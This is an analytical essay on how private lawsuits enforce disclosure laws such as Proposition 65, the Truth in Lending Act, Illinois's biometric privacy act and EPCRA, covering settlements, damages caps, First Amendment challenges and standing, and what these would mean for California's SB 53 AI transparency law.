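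During the 60 days, the Attorney General or a local prosecutor can take over the case. If one of them sues and pursues the case diligently, the private claimant can't sue over the same violation. The Attorney General did something similar with PAFCO, a seafood distributor, investigating after private enforcers had sent several notices about lead and cadmium, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seafood Distributor Paying $248K for Prop 65 Violations* (2026). PAFCO agreed to pay $248,000 in penalties, give warnings and reduce contamination during processing. Regulatory Oversight's *California AG Resolves Litigation Alleging Elevated Levels of Cadmium and Lead* (2026) reports that other sellers could ask to join the deal, on terms that might include payments to private enforcers. The act also allows public lawyers who bring a case to recover the costs of a private party who sent the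 notice and helped.

A Proposition 65 notice presses public lawyers to decide whether to sue, because a private suit can follow if they do nothing. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex put no such pressure on the Attorney General.

If the Attorney General concludes that a claim is baseless, he must write to both sides to say so. The letter doesn't itself bar the suit, and the absence of a letter doesn't count as approval. If the judge finds that no exposure occurred or was threatened, he or she can privately review the evidence behind the certificate and treat the suit as frivolous if there was no credible basis for it.

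A successful claimant can get an injunction and a civil penalty of up to $2,500 a day for each violation. At the maximum rate, a violation that lasted 400 days would carry a $1 million penalty, the most that SB 53 allows for one violation by a large AI developer. Judges set the amount after considering, among other things, how serious the violation was, whether the business tried to comply and how the penalty would affect it. The state keeps 75% of the penalty and the claimant gets 25%. The judge can also order the business to pay the claimant's lawyers' fees under California's general statute on cases that benefit the public.

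Many cases settle. After a suit begins, a judge must approve any settlement, and the claimant must send the papers to the Attorney General, who can object. If the parties settle before any suit, no judge is involved, but the Attorney General still receives a copy and can publish a letter criticising the deal. The California Attorney General's *Ema Bell v. Geomar* (2026) explains that his office reviewed a settlement, asked for changes and decided not to object once the parties had made them.

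### Where the money goes

The newest yearly summary indexed in the California Attorney General's *Annual Settlement Reports* covers 2019. Private enforcers reached 898 settlements that year, worth $29.8 million, and lawyers received about three quarters of the money. The table, from the California Attorney General's *Proposition 65 Executive Summary 2019 Private Settlements*, compares the total with two enforcers that had very different results. "Payments in lieu" replace penalties and go to the enforcer or another group, usually for related environmental work.

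| 2019 | All private enforcers | APS&EE, LLC | Ema Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlements | 898 | 22 | 43 |
| Total paid | $29.8 million | $1.42 million | $793,000 |
| Civil penalties | $5.4 million (18%) | $973,000 (68%) | $68,750 (9%) |
| Lawyers' fees and costs | $22.7 million (76%) | $449,482 (32%) | $724,250 (91%) |
| Payments in lieu of penalties | $1.7 million (6%) | None | None |

Bell's settlements averaged about $18,400, of which about $16,800 went to lawyers. Her quarter of the penalties came to roughly $400 a case. For all enforcers together, the quarter share was about $1.4 million, compared with $22.7 million in fees. Fees pay for most of the litigation, although private enforcers got the name "bounty hunters" from their share of the penalties.

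The totals have since grown quickly. CalChamber, citing the Attorney General's data, reports more than 890 settlements worth $26 million in 2022 and more than 1,300 worth $101.5 million in 2024. The average settlement rose from about $33,000 in 2019 to about $78,000 in 2024, although a few very large settlements could account for much of the rise. CalChamber doesn't divide the later totals between penalties and fees.

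### Needless warnings, cheap settlements and safer products

Businesses complain that the act rewards lawyers for suing over trivial exposures. A company facing an $18,000 demand may pay it even if the product is safe, because proving the exposure level would take experts and a trial. CalChamber also blames the suits for the large number of warnings on products with "negligible or no real risk", which leads shoppers to ignore the serious ones. Companies do have an incentive to warn unnecessarily, because a warning costs little and protects them from suit, and the act has no penalty for warning too much.

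CalChamber has a stake in this dispute, but the Attorney General has documented some of the same abuses. The California Assembly's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026), an analysis for lawmakers, describes a settlement with the tuna company Bumble Bee that, in the Attorney General's view, let mercury exposure rise without any warning to consumers. In another case, over benzene from propane tanks, his office objected that the agreed warnings would never reach the tanks' users. Judges approved both settlements anyway. In a 2014 case, a judge approved the lawyers' fees after writing that they "appear to be excessive."

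The evidence that the act made products safer comes mostly from the Attorney General's office. Bonta told lawmakers that enforcement had led companies to reformulate products and had significantly cut exposure to lead and other toxic chemicals. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026) quotes his list of products, which includes infant formula, ceramic tableware, children's jewellery, artificial turf and vitamin supplements. He was promoting a bill, and the analysis gives no before-and-after measurements. But the effect is plausible, since a company can avoid both the warning and further enforcement by removing the chemical. Even National Law Review's *New California Law Reshapes Court Approval of Proposition 65 Settlements*, which is hostile to private enforcers, acknowledges that many settlements reduce exposure or add missing warnings.

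A disclosure duty can therefore change a company's conduct even when nobody reads the disclosure, if the company would rather fix the problem than admit to it. The duty has less effect when the admission does the company little harm, as when all its competitors carry the same warning.

### How California has tried to fix it

Legislators can amend Proposition 65 only by a two-thirds vote in both houses, and only to further its purposes. They have mostly added checks on claimants. In 2001 they created the certificate of merit and the list of factors for setting penalties. In 2017 they required the Attorney General to write to the parties after finding a claim baseless. A 2015 bill to restrict suits against firms with 25 or fewer employees failed, as did a 2024 bill to require recent product tests.

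The 2013 reform, AB 227, created a notice-and-cure rule for four common situations: alcohol served on the premises, chemicals that form when a restaurant cooks food, tobacco smoke where smoking is allowed, and exhaust in parking garages. If a business corrects the violation within 14 days and agrees to a $500 penalty, adjusted for inflation, the person who sent the notice can't sue over it. That person gets a quarter of the penalty and no lawyers' fees. Each business can do this only once for the same exposure on the same premises, and public prosecutors can still sue.

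The rule removed most of the money from these cases, but enforcers still send notices. A National Law Review article describes one who sent 143 notices to restaurants in Santa Monica in 2024, mostly between August and November. When the article was published, five had ended in $500 payments. If all 143 restaurants had paid that sum, the enforcer's share would have been $17,875.

The latest reform, which Newsom signed on 27 September 2026, applies to settlements that claimants submit to a judge from January 2027. CalMatters' *AB 2577* (2026) explains that the judge must find that the settlement is in the public interest and provides a public benefit. A settlement that reduces exposure or adds a missing warning is presumed to do so. If the Attorney General objects only to the fees, the judge can approve the rest at once and decide the fees later. Previously, judges had to accept or reject the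 whole deal. In a 2024 case against Amazon, a judge upheld the Attorney General's objection to the fees, and renegotiating them delayed the rest of the settlement.

### When a warning becomes compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Judges normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that compels speech, so the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass this test. Commercial speech, which broadly means speech about a sale, gets less protection. Under the US Supreme Court's 1980 *Central Hudson* decision, a law regulating commercial speech must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

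States face an easier test when they require ordinary consumer disclosures. It comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer whose advertisement didn't mention that clients who lost might owe court costs. A state may require a seller to give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

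Courts usually uphold Proposition 65 warnings as consumer disclosures, but the Ninth Circuit has rejected two where scientists disagreed about the risk. One was for acrylamide, which forms when starchy food is fried, roasted or baked. Acrylamide causes cancer in laboratory animals, but studies of human diets have not established that it does so in people. CalChamber sued in 2019 to stop new lawsuits over acrylamide in food, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction. The judges thought the warning was probably misleading because shoppers would take "known to the State of California to cause cancer" to mean that the food was known to cause cancer in humans.

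Private suits also counted against the law. Its defenders argued that a food company could write its own, more careful warning. The judges accepted the trial judge's finding that this option was of little use, because a company that departed from the approved wording would face a heavy burden of litigation. The threat of suits pushed companies towards the approved wording, which the judges found misleading.

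A private enforcer, the Council for Education and Research on Toxics, appealed, arguing that the injunction violated its constitutional right to go to court. The judges disagreed, because that right doesn't protect suits to enforce an unconstitutional requirement. In 2025 a trial judge made the injunction permanent. According to National Law Review, it binds the Attorney General and all private enforcers, and the Attorney General appealed that June.

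The other case concerned glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. An agency of the World Health Organization classified it as probably carcinogenic in 2015, which put it on California's list, but the US Environmental Protection Agency and most other regulators disagreed. Farm groups and the manufacturer, Monsanto, sued. California argued that the companies faced little risk because few products would exceed its safe level for glyphosate. The trial judge rejected this argument in 2018, partly because private enforcers could sue a company even if its product was below that level. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the companies by two votes to one. It held that the warning was too controversial for the *Zauderer* test and failed the stricter one, since California could publicise its view of glyphosate itself. A milder warning that the state drafted during the litigation did not change the result.

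The approach is spreading to other chemicals. Greenberg Traurig reports that private enforcers filed more than 100 suits over diethanolamine, an ingredient in cosmetics, in 2025 and 2026. An industry group challenged the cancer warning under the First Amendment, and in June 2026 the Attorney General agreed to a judgment in the group's favour.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block AB 2013, a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, three days before it took effect. xAI claims that the law takes trade secrets without compensation, compels speech and is too vague, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. On 4 March 2026 the trial judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continues.

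Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes his reasoning that a state can compel disclosures that inform "actual or potential" buyers even when the disclosure proposes no sale. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that xAI lost on trade secrets because it described the AI industry in general terms and didn't show what was distinctive about its own datasets. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without suing. But Bernal's order is only a preliminary win for the state. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", which fell short of the likelihood it needed.

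xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the classification of the speech could decide the case. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the summaries to an ingredient label and note that xAI had told Bernal that consumers don't care about training data. If that were true, the summaries would look less like information for a purchase and more like speech on a public controversy. California answered that the law serves "an important governmental interest", according to Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A supporting brief, *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), asks for the *Zauderer* test. The judges heard argument on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled ten days later, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported.

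The Ninth Circuit has been more skeptical of laws that require companies to report their judgments than of laws that require them to report plain facts. In 2024 it ruled for the social media company X against a California law that required platforms to report how they define and moderate hate speech and extremism. The same year it blocked a requirement that companies assess in writing how their online services might expose children to harmful content. In November 2026, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, it let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report other indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

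On that pattern, parts of SB 53 look safer from legal challenge than others. A model's release date, its supported languages and a score of 20 out of 100 on pathogen questions are plain facts, but an assessment of whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe is a disputed judgment about the future. California can reply that the assessment concerns the developer's own product and that the developer chooses the words, whereas companies under Proposition 65 faced strong pressure to use the state's wording.

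### What private suits would add to the risk

xAI's case shows that developers will challenge a disclosure law that contains no private right to sue. Adding one would give them better arguments. The most direct is the one from the acrylamide case, that the threat of suits makes the duty unduly burdensome. A developer may now describe its approach to risk in its own way, and if only the Attorney General enforces the act, it can ask his office what he expects. If anyone could sue over a "compliant" document, the developer's lawyers would favour whatever wording had survived earlier suits. The developer could then argue that its freedom to choose its own words existed only on paper.

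Private enforcement would also strengthen the objection that SB 53 is vague. The law doesn't specify how much detail a summary of a risk assessment needs. A single public enforcer can choose one interpretation and publish it, but hundreds of private claimants may each have their own, and some would earn fees by arguing for the strictest.

Private suits would also make it easier for developers to bring a constitutional challenge early. An attorney general can head off a challenge by promising not to enforce a doubtful provision, but that promise doesn't bind private plaintiffs, as the glyphosate companies pointed out. If the developers won, an injunction like the one over acrylamide could bind private plaintiffs as well as the state.

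The risk a private suit adds depends on what it alleges. A claim that a developer published no transparency report concerns a plain fact, and the developer would have to argue that the whole duty is unconstitutional. A claim that a developer misreported a test result raises little difficulty, because the First Amendment doesn't protect false or misleading commercial speech. A claim that an honest report should have described the danger in stronger terms is more vulnerable, because the claimant would be asking a judge to make a company endorse one side of a scientific dispute. The Ninth Circuit refused to allow that for acrylamide and glyphosate.

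## Loan terms and biometric notices: fixed damages without proof of reliance

Private enforcers of Proposition 65 hand three quarters of each civil penalty to the state. Under the federal Truth in Lending Act and Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, a sum set by statute goes directly to the person who did not get a required disclosure. That person doesn't have to prove that they would have read the disclosure or that its absence caused them any loss. Congress passed the lending law in 1968 and spent years adding limits to it. Illinois passed the biometric law in 2008 with few limits on total damages, and by 2023 one hamburger chain estimated that it could owe its workers more than $17 billion.

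### What a borrower can recover

The Truth in Lending Act requires lenders to state the cost of a loan in standard terms so borrowers can compare offers. The main terms are the finance charge, which is the cost of credit in dollars, and the annual percentage rate, which expresses that cost as a yearly rate. If a lender leaves out or misstates a required term, the borrower can sue for actual damages, statutory damages and lawyers' fees.

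Actual damages cover only a loss that resulted from the lender's failure. The clause on statutory damages has no such causation language, as Aaron Hall's *The Truth in Lending Act* explains, so the borrower doesn't have to show reliance or injury. The award is generally twice the finance charge, within a range that depends on the type of credit. For a credit card or other open-ended account that isn't secured on a home, the range is $500 to $5,000. A cardholder who paid $900 in interest would get $1,800, and one who paid $40 would get the $500 minimum, even if neither had ever opened a statement.

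Most federal appeals courts that have ruled on the question, including the Ninth and Eleventh Circuits, require borrowers to prove reliance to recover actual damages. Suppose a lender states a rate of 8% on a one-year, $10,000 loan when the true rate is 10%. The borrower pays about $200 more than she expected. To recover it, she must show that she would have borrowed more cheaply elsewhere, or not at all, had she known. If every other lender was also charging 10%, she may have lost nothing. Few borrowers can prove what they would have done, so statutory damages are probably the main reason lawyers take these cases.

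### How Congress limited the awards

The original act set a minimum award of $100 and had no special limit for class actions, in which one claimant sues for a whole group. In the early 1970s a cardholder sued Chemical Bank on behalf of about 130,000 customers over an interest rate missing from some statements. The minimum awards would have totaled $13 million. In 1972 Judge Marvin Frankel refused to let the case proceed as a class action, partly because he thought the sum could ruin the bank over a technical breach that had harmed nobody.

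Congress responded in 1974 with a cap, which it has since raised. PolicyRisk's *Title 15 Commerce and Trade* gives the current text, under which class members have no guaranteed minimum and their total statutory damages can't exceed $1 million or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. The cap applies to all class actions over the same failure by the same lender, so lawyers can't avoid it by filing several. When setting an award within the cap, the judge considers how persistent and deliberate the failures were, how many people they affected and what the lender can afford. The cap doesn't limit actual damages or lawyers' fees.

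In 1980 Congress also shortened the list of breaches that lead to statutory damages. For an ordinary instalment loan, the list includes the amount financed, the finance charge, the annual percentage rate, the total and schedule of payments, and any claim the lender takes on the borrower's property. A lender that fails to disclose its late-payment charge still breaks the law, but the borrower gets no statutory damages for it. A separate rule treats the stated rate on an ordinary loan as accurate if it is within an eighth of a percentage point of the true one. Because Congress decided in advance which facts matter and how large an error has to be, the parties don't have to argue about materiality in each case. A borrower gets only one recovery for several omissions in the same loan.

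A lender can escape liability by correcting an error within 60 days of discovering it, if the borrower hasn't already sued or complained in writing. The lender must tell the borrower about the error and adjust the account so that she pays no more than it disclosed. In the example above, it would have to charge her 8%.

The act also gives lenders a defence for good-faith errors if they prove that the violation was unintentional and happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. Typing mistakes, miscalculations and computer faults can qualify, but mistakes about what the law requires do not.

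Most of these limits would work in an AI disclosure law. Legislators could attach a fixed sum to a missing summary of risk assessments but not to a missing list of supported languages, which would remove the most trivial claims against Developer A. Developer B, which published a pathogen result of 2 instead of 20, would have a defence if its staff had routinely checked figures against the test records. The right to correct errors fits less well. A lender can make its mistake harmless by charging the rate it stated, but B can't make its model as safe as the wrong figure suggested. It can only publish the right figure, and by then customers may have relied on the wrong one for months.

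### Illinois's biometric privacy law

The Biometric Information Privacy Act covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of the face or hand. Section 15(a) requires a company that holds such data to publish a written policy on how long it keeps them and how it destroys them. The company must destroy them once they have served their purpose, or within three years of the person's last dealings with it, whichever comes first. Before a company collects the data, section 15(b) requires it to tell each person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and to get a signed release.

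Section 15(a) resembles SB 53's duty to publish a frontier AI framework because the company writes its own policy and posts it publicly. Section 15(b) is closer to a loan disclosure because the company owes the notice to a particular person at a particular time.

Any person "aggrieved" by a violation can sue. The award is $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if they are greater, and the judge can add lawyers' fees and an injunction. A plaintiff must therefore prove at least negligence to collect the fixed sums, which a borrower suing over loan terms doesn't have to do. This may matter little in practice, because a company that collects fingerprints without finding out what the law requires will usually look careless.

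The Illinois Supreme Court considered the meaning of "aggrieved" in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp* (2019). Stacy Rosenbach had bought her 14-year-old son, Alexander, a season pass to a Six Flags amusement park. When he arrived on a school trip, staff scanned his thumb to issue the pass. According to the complaint, Six Flags gave the family no written notice, did not ask for consent, and kept the data although he never went back. The family did not claim that anyone had misused the thumbprint. An appeals court had held that a merely "technical" violation did not make him aggrieved.

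All seven justices disagreed. Chief Justice Karmeier wrote that a person is aggrieved when someone invades their legal rights, whether or not they suffer a loss. He pointed out that legislators had required actual damage in the state's consumer fraud law but not in this act. He also reasoned that because people cannot replace a compromised fingerprint, making them wait for harm before suing would defeat the act's purpose of preventing it. Private suits were the act's only enforcement mechanism, he added, so the threat of them had to be substantial.

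The first of these arguments about purpose also applies to SB 53's reports on catastrophic risk, but the second does not, because the Attorney General can enforce that act.

### Counting every scan

*Rosenbach* settled who could sue but not how many awards each person could get. That question came up in a dispute over whether a claimant had sued too late. Latrina Cothron managed a restaurant for the hamburger chain White Castle, which required staff to scan a fingerprint to see their pay slips and use its computers. White Castle argued that her claim arose with the first scan after the act took effect in 2008, so the time limit had run out.

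In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled against White Castle by four votes to three, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023). It held that a separate claim arises each time a company scans someone's biometric data, or transmits them to a third party, in violation of the act. White Castle had argued that the act's phrase "unless it first" described a single moment. The majority answered that the phrase describes what the company must do before collecting the data, according to the Legislative Reference Bureau's *2023 Case Report* (2023), a summary for Illinois legislators. The dissenting justices argued that a person loses control of a fingerprint only once, the first time a company takes it.

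The ruling kept Cothron's suit alive and stopped companies from becoming immune by breaking the law for long enough. But it also suggested that every scan could earn a separate award. White Castle, which had used workers' fingerprints to run its computer system, estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers, or almost $1.8 million each, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Justices Knowingly Interpret BIPA to Include ‘Annihilative,’ ‘Punitive’ and ‘Crippling Liability’*.

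The majority thought legislators should deal with excessive awards and suggested that they clarify the act. Judges already had some discretion, because the act provides that a winning claimant "may" recover the fixed sums. White Castle never paid anything like its estimate. In *Plaintiff's Unopposed Motion for and Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Approval* (2024), Cothron's lawyers sought approval for a settlement of about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 per worker before fees. The theoretical total still matters, because a company will pay to avoid even a small chance of bankruptcy. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's defence-side *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*, lawyers used the threat of "annihilative damages" to inflate their settlement demands.

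### The 2024 amendment

The Illinois General Assembly amended the act in August 2024. Under *740 ILCS 14/20*, a company that repeatedly collects the same data from the same person by the same method now commits one violation, for which that person can get "at most, one recovery". A similar rule covers repeated disclosures to the same recipient. The amendment also lets people sign the release electronically.

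The amendment did not specify whether it applied to pending suits. Most trial judges who considered the question decided that it did not, according to Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Certifies Interlocutory Appeal To Seventh Circuit*. On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, held in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that it did. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged that the railway had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. At $5,000 a scan he could have asked for $7.5 million, but under the amendment he can get at most $5,000 for those scans.

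Duffy, Ortiz and Moore (2026), in *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling*, explain the court's reasoning. Illinois courts apply procedural changes to pending cases but normally apply changes in substantive rights only to later conduct, and they treat changes that affect only remedies as procedural. The amendment changed what a claimant can recover but not the companies' duties. Clay argued that it reduced the damages for past conduct. The judges answered that *Cothron* had decided when claims arise, not how many awards a claimant must receive, so the amendment took away nothing that Clay was certain to get.

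In *Clay*, the Seventh Circuit predicted what the Illinois Supreme Court would decide, and state judges don't have to follow that prediction. No Illinois appeals court had ruled on the question when Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* appeared. *Clay* may also move some claims to state court, because federal judges can hear many of these suits only if more than $75,000 is at stake, or more than $5 million in a large class action. A claim that has shrunk to $5,000 may no longer qualify.

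The amendment covers repeated collection and disclosure but, as Duffy and colleagues note, doesn't expressly limit awards for breaches of section 15(a), the duty to publish a retention policy. A claimant could still argue that each day without a policy is a separate violation, though a judge would have discretion to refuse a separate award for each day.

### A duty owed to the public at large

The Seventh Circuit's *Christine Bryant v. Compass Group U.S.A., Inc* (2020) exposed a different weakness in Section 15(a). Bryant worked at a call centre where the vending machines took payment by fingerprint. She sued their operator, Compass, in Illinois state court, alleging that it had published no retention policy and had collected her fingerprint without written notice or consent. Compass moved the case to federal court. The parties then reversed their usual positions, with Bryant denying that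 she had suffered the kind of harm federal courts require and Compass insisting that she had.

The judges let Bryant's claim about notice and consent stay in federal court, but not her claim about the missing policy. Compass had denied her information she needed to decide whether to hand over her fingerprint. Orrick's *Seventh Circuit Bolsters Article III Standing* (2020) reports that the judges rejected federal standing for the policy claim because a company owes the duty to publish the policy "to the public generally", and Bryant had not alleged that its absence harmed her in particular.

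The Seventh Circuit later amended the opinion to clarify that this part covered only the duty to publish a policy, not the duty to follow one. Six months after the original ruling, in *Fox v. Dakkota Integrated Systems*, the court held that a former factory worker had standing to sue her employer for keeping her handprint data after she left. Keeping her data affected her individually, while the failure to publish a policy affects everyone in the same way.

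*Bryant* left claims over missing policies to state courts, where *Rosenbach* allows a suit without further harm. The same would probably happen if Illinois legislators copied the biometric law's private right to sue into their AI act. A federal judge would probably find that Developer A owed its transparency report to the public at large and decline to hear a customer's claim over its absence. A state judge could hear the claim, but would have to decide who is "aggrieved". In a biometric case, that is the person whose fingerprint the company has taken. No one has an equivalent connection to an AI safety report, so the judge might choose paying customers. If the judge instead chose all of Illinois's more than 12 million residents, damages of $1,000 each for a single missing report would exceed $12 billion.

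Developer C's customers would have trouble even under the distinction drawn in *Fox*. C breaks its own policy when it skips the outside test it promised, but this affects each customer in the same way as everyone else.

### One missing notice and a million users

Suppose a companion chatbot runs without its AI notice for a month, and one million people each open it 30 times. Nobody is harmed, so users would recover nothing under California's SB 243, which requires an injury for its $1,000 award. The table applies rules that don't require an injury. The first two rows assume negligence and a full award for every user, and the last two show the most a class could win in statutory damages under the Truth in Lending cap.

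| Rule | Calculation | Total | Per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 per person | 1 million × $1,000 | $1 billion | $1,000 |
| $1,000 per viewing | 30 million × $1,000 | $30 billion | $30,000 |
| Truth in Lending cap, operator worth $20 million | 1% of $20 million | $200,000 | 20 cents |
| Truth in Lending cap, operator worth $100 million or more | Fixed maximum | $1 million | $1 |

Illinois's 2024 amendment counts damages by person, which moves a company from the second row to the first. Damages would fall from $30 billion to $1 billion, still 50 times what the $20 million operator is worth. The total would no longer grow with the number of viewings, but it would still grow with the number of users, which is large for popular AI products.

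The Truth in Lending cap has the opposite problem. At $1,000 each, 1,000 users would reach the $1 million maximum, so an operator that left out the notice for a million people would owe no more than one that left it out for a thousand. A company worth $50 billion could treat that as a minor expense. Split among a million users, the payments would also be too small to be worth sending. A lawyer might still take the case, because the cap doesn't limit attorney's fees, which would probably exceed anything the users received.

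The cap applies only to class actions, so users could avoid it by suing separately. If 5,000 of them each won $1,000, the operator would owe $5 million, five times the most that all million users could win as a class. But people who have lost nothing seldom sue, and each would need a lawyer willing to take the case.

The cap is weak against large companies mainly because of the fixed $1 million limit. If legislators kept only the limit of 1% of net worth, the operator worth $20 million would still owe at most $200,000, while the company worth $50 billion would owe up to $500 million, or $500 per user.

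## Missing toxic chemical reports: when federal courts will not hear the case

A statute can entitle people to money when they do not get a required disclosure, but federal courts hear only claimants who have standing, a requirement that judges derive from Article III of the Constitution and that Congress cannot waive. The closest parallel to a missing AI safety report is *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998). A company had ignored a federal disclosure law for about seven years, and Congress had expressly allowed members of the public to sue. The group that sued still lost, because the company filed its reports just before the case began.

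### Seven years of missing forms

The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 requires companies that use certain hazardous chemicals to file two forms a year. One lists the chemicals at a site and their quantities. The other covers toxic chemicals, including how the company disposes of its waste and how much it released into the environment.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and state and local governments can enforce these duties, and so can "any person". A private claimant can seek an injunction and civil penalties after a 60-day notice procedure much like Proposition 65's, but any penalties go entirely to the US Treasury.

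In 1995 Citizens for a Better Environment notified the Steel Company, a small Chicago manufacturer, that it had filed neither form since the first deadlines in 1988. The claim was true, and the company then filed all the overdue forms. The EPA chose not to act, and the group sued after the 60-day notice period ended.

Every justice agreed that the group should lose. Three ruled against it because they read the act as not allowing suits over breaches that had already ended. The other six held that the group lacked standing. Justice Antonin Scalia's main opinion applied a three-part test: the claimant must have suffered a concrete injury, the defendant must have caused it, and a ruling for the claimant must be likely to redress it.

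The group said a lack of information had injured it. Its members near the plant used such data to learn about toxic releases, plan for accidents and press for reductions. Scalia left open whether being deprived of this information was a concrete injury, which the Court had never decided. The group could show causation because the company had failed to file the forms. The case failed for lack of redress, because none of the relief the group sought would make up for having received the information late.

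| What the group asked for | Why it would not redress the injury |
|---|---|
| A declaration that the company broke the law | Nobody disputed that it had |
| Civil penalties of $25,000 a day per violation | The money would go to the Treasury, not the group |
| The costs of investigating and suing | Nobody gains standing by suing for the cost of the suit |
| Power to inspect the plant, and copies of its reports to the EPA | These could only deter future breaches, and the group had not alleged that any were likely |

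Justice Stevens, one of the other three, objected that by the majority's logic, the group would have had standing if Congress had awarded it even a token payment. He thought a penalty paid to the government could also redress an injury, because it punishes the offender and deters a repeat. Private prosecutors in England and the American colonies had never needed a financial stake. But he also thought the notice period existed to let companies comply, which would make little sense if they could still face a private suit after complying. *EPCRA Citizen Suits After Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (Hecker, 1998) explored how Congress could restore the public's power to sue over past reporting failures.

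The group's notice brought in seven years of forms without a court order, but a company can wait for such a notice before it discloses anything. If SB 53 had the same clause, Developer A could publish nothing until someone complained, then post its transparency report within 60 days. A private claimant would then have nothing to win in federal court, although the Attorney General could still seek a penalty.

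### A breach that continues after the suit begins

In a pollution case two years later, the Supreme Court limited the effect of *Steel Co.* Laidlaw ran a hazardous waste incinerator in South Carolina, and the incinerator's wastewater plant repeatedly released more mercury into the North Tyger River than its permit allowed. When Friends of the Earth and another group gave notice in April 1992 that they planned to sue, Laidlaw asked the state regulator to sue it first. Laidlaw and the regulator settled on the last day of the notice period, for $100,000 and a promise to make "every effort" to comply, but the groups still sued.

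Laidlaw exceeded its mercury limit 13 more times before the trial judge ruled in 1997. By then it was largely obeying its permit, so the judge refused an injunction but imposed a penalty of $405,800, well under half of the $1.09 million that Laidlaw had gained by breaking the limit. An appeals court ordered the case dismissed under *Steel Co.* because this penalty, too, would go to the Treasury.

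In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Friends of the Earth, Inc. v. Laidlaw Environmental Services (TOC), Inc.* (2000), Justice Ginsburg, writing for seven justices, reasoned that people harmed by a continuing breach benefit from a penalty that makes the defendant stop, whoever receives the money. *Steel Co.* covered only breaches that had ended before the suit. A defendant that starts complying after the case has begun can have it dismissed on that ground only by making it "absolutely clear" that the breach cannot reasonably be expected to happen again.

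The date a suit is filed could decide a case over a missing AI report. If the developer's report is still missing when the suit begins, the claimant can ask for an order to publish it and, if the statute allows, a penalty. Posting the report a week later would make the order pointless but might not end the claim for a penalty, especially if the developer releases several models a year and has skipped the report before. The claimant would still need to show an injury. Friends of the Earth had members who used the river, whereas someone who wants a safety report may have lost only the chance to read it.

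### When missing information counts as an injury

Three months after *Steel Co.*, the Court took up the question that Scalia had left open. A group of voters believed that AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying organisation, was legally a "political committee" and therefore had to publish its donors and campaign spending. The Federal Election Commission rejected their complaint, and election law allowed them to challenge that decision in court.

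In *Federal Election Com'n v. Akins* (1998), Justice Breyer wrote for a six-justice majority of the U.S. Supreme Court that a group of voters had suffered an injury because they could not get information that, as they read the law, AIPAC had to make public. The information would have helped them judge candidates. The commission objected that all voters shared this grievance. Breyer answered that a harm can be concrete even if many people share it, and that federal courts refuse to hear abstract complaints that someone is disobeying the law.

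FEC v. Akins is the best precedent for someone who wants an unpublished safety report, but a developer could distinguish it. Justice Breyer stressed that the information related directly to voting, "the most basic of political rights". The plaintiffs were voters suing a federal agency over its legal error, under a statute that let them do so. SB 53 has no procedure for challenging the Attorney General's decision to ignore a complaint.

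### The credit files that nobody saw

In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a man sued a website that had published a false profile of him. The Court held that a breach of a statutory right is not automatically an injury, even if Congress has authorised the suit. The harm must be "concrete", meaning real and not abstract. But the Court also cited *Akins* as a case in which the claimant need not show any harm beyond the one Congress had identified. Lower courts applied *Spokeo* inconsistently. According to *Amicus Briefs*, a page by the privacy group EPIC, one court might treat a single unwanted robocall as a concrete injury while another would not.

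The U.S. Supreme Court made the test stricter in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, sold businesses an alert that flagged customers whose names matched a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. TransUnion compared only first and last names. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of the alert, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files contained the alert.

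TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 of them, including Ramirez, to other businesses during the seven months at issue. The files of the other 6,332 contained the same kind of alert, but TransUnion sent none of those files to a business in that period. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for a five-justice majority, held that the first group had standing because telling a business that someone may be a terrorist closely resembles defamation. He held that the second group lacked standing, comparing their files to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. The lower courts had awarded each person about $4,900, so the 6,332 accounted for about $31 million of the $40 million total.

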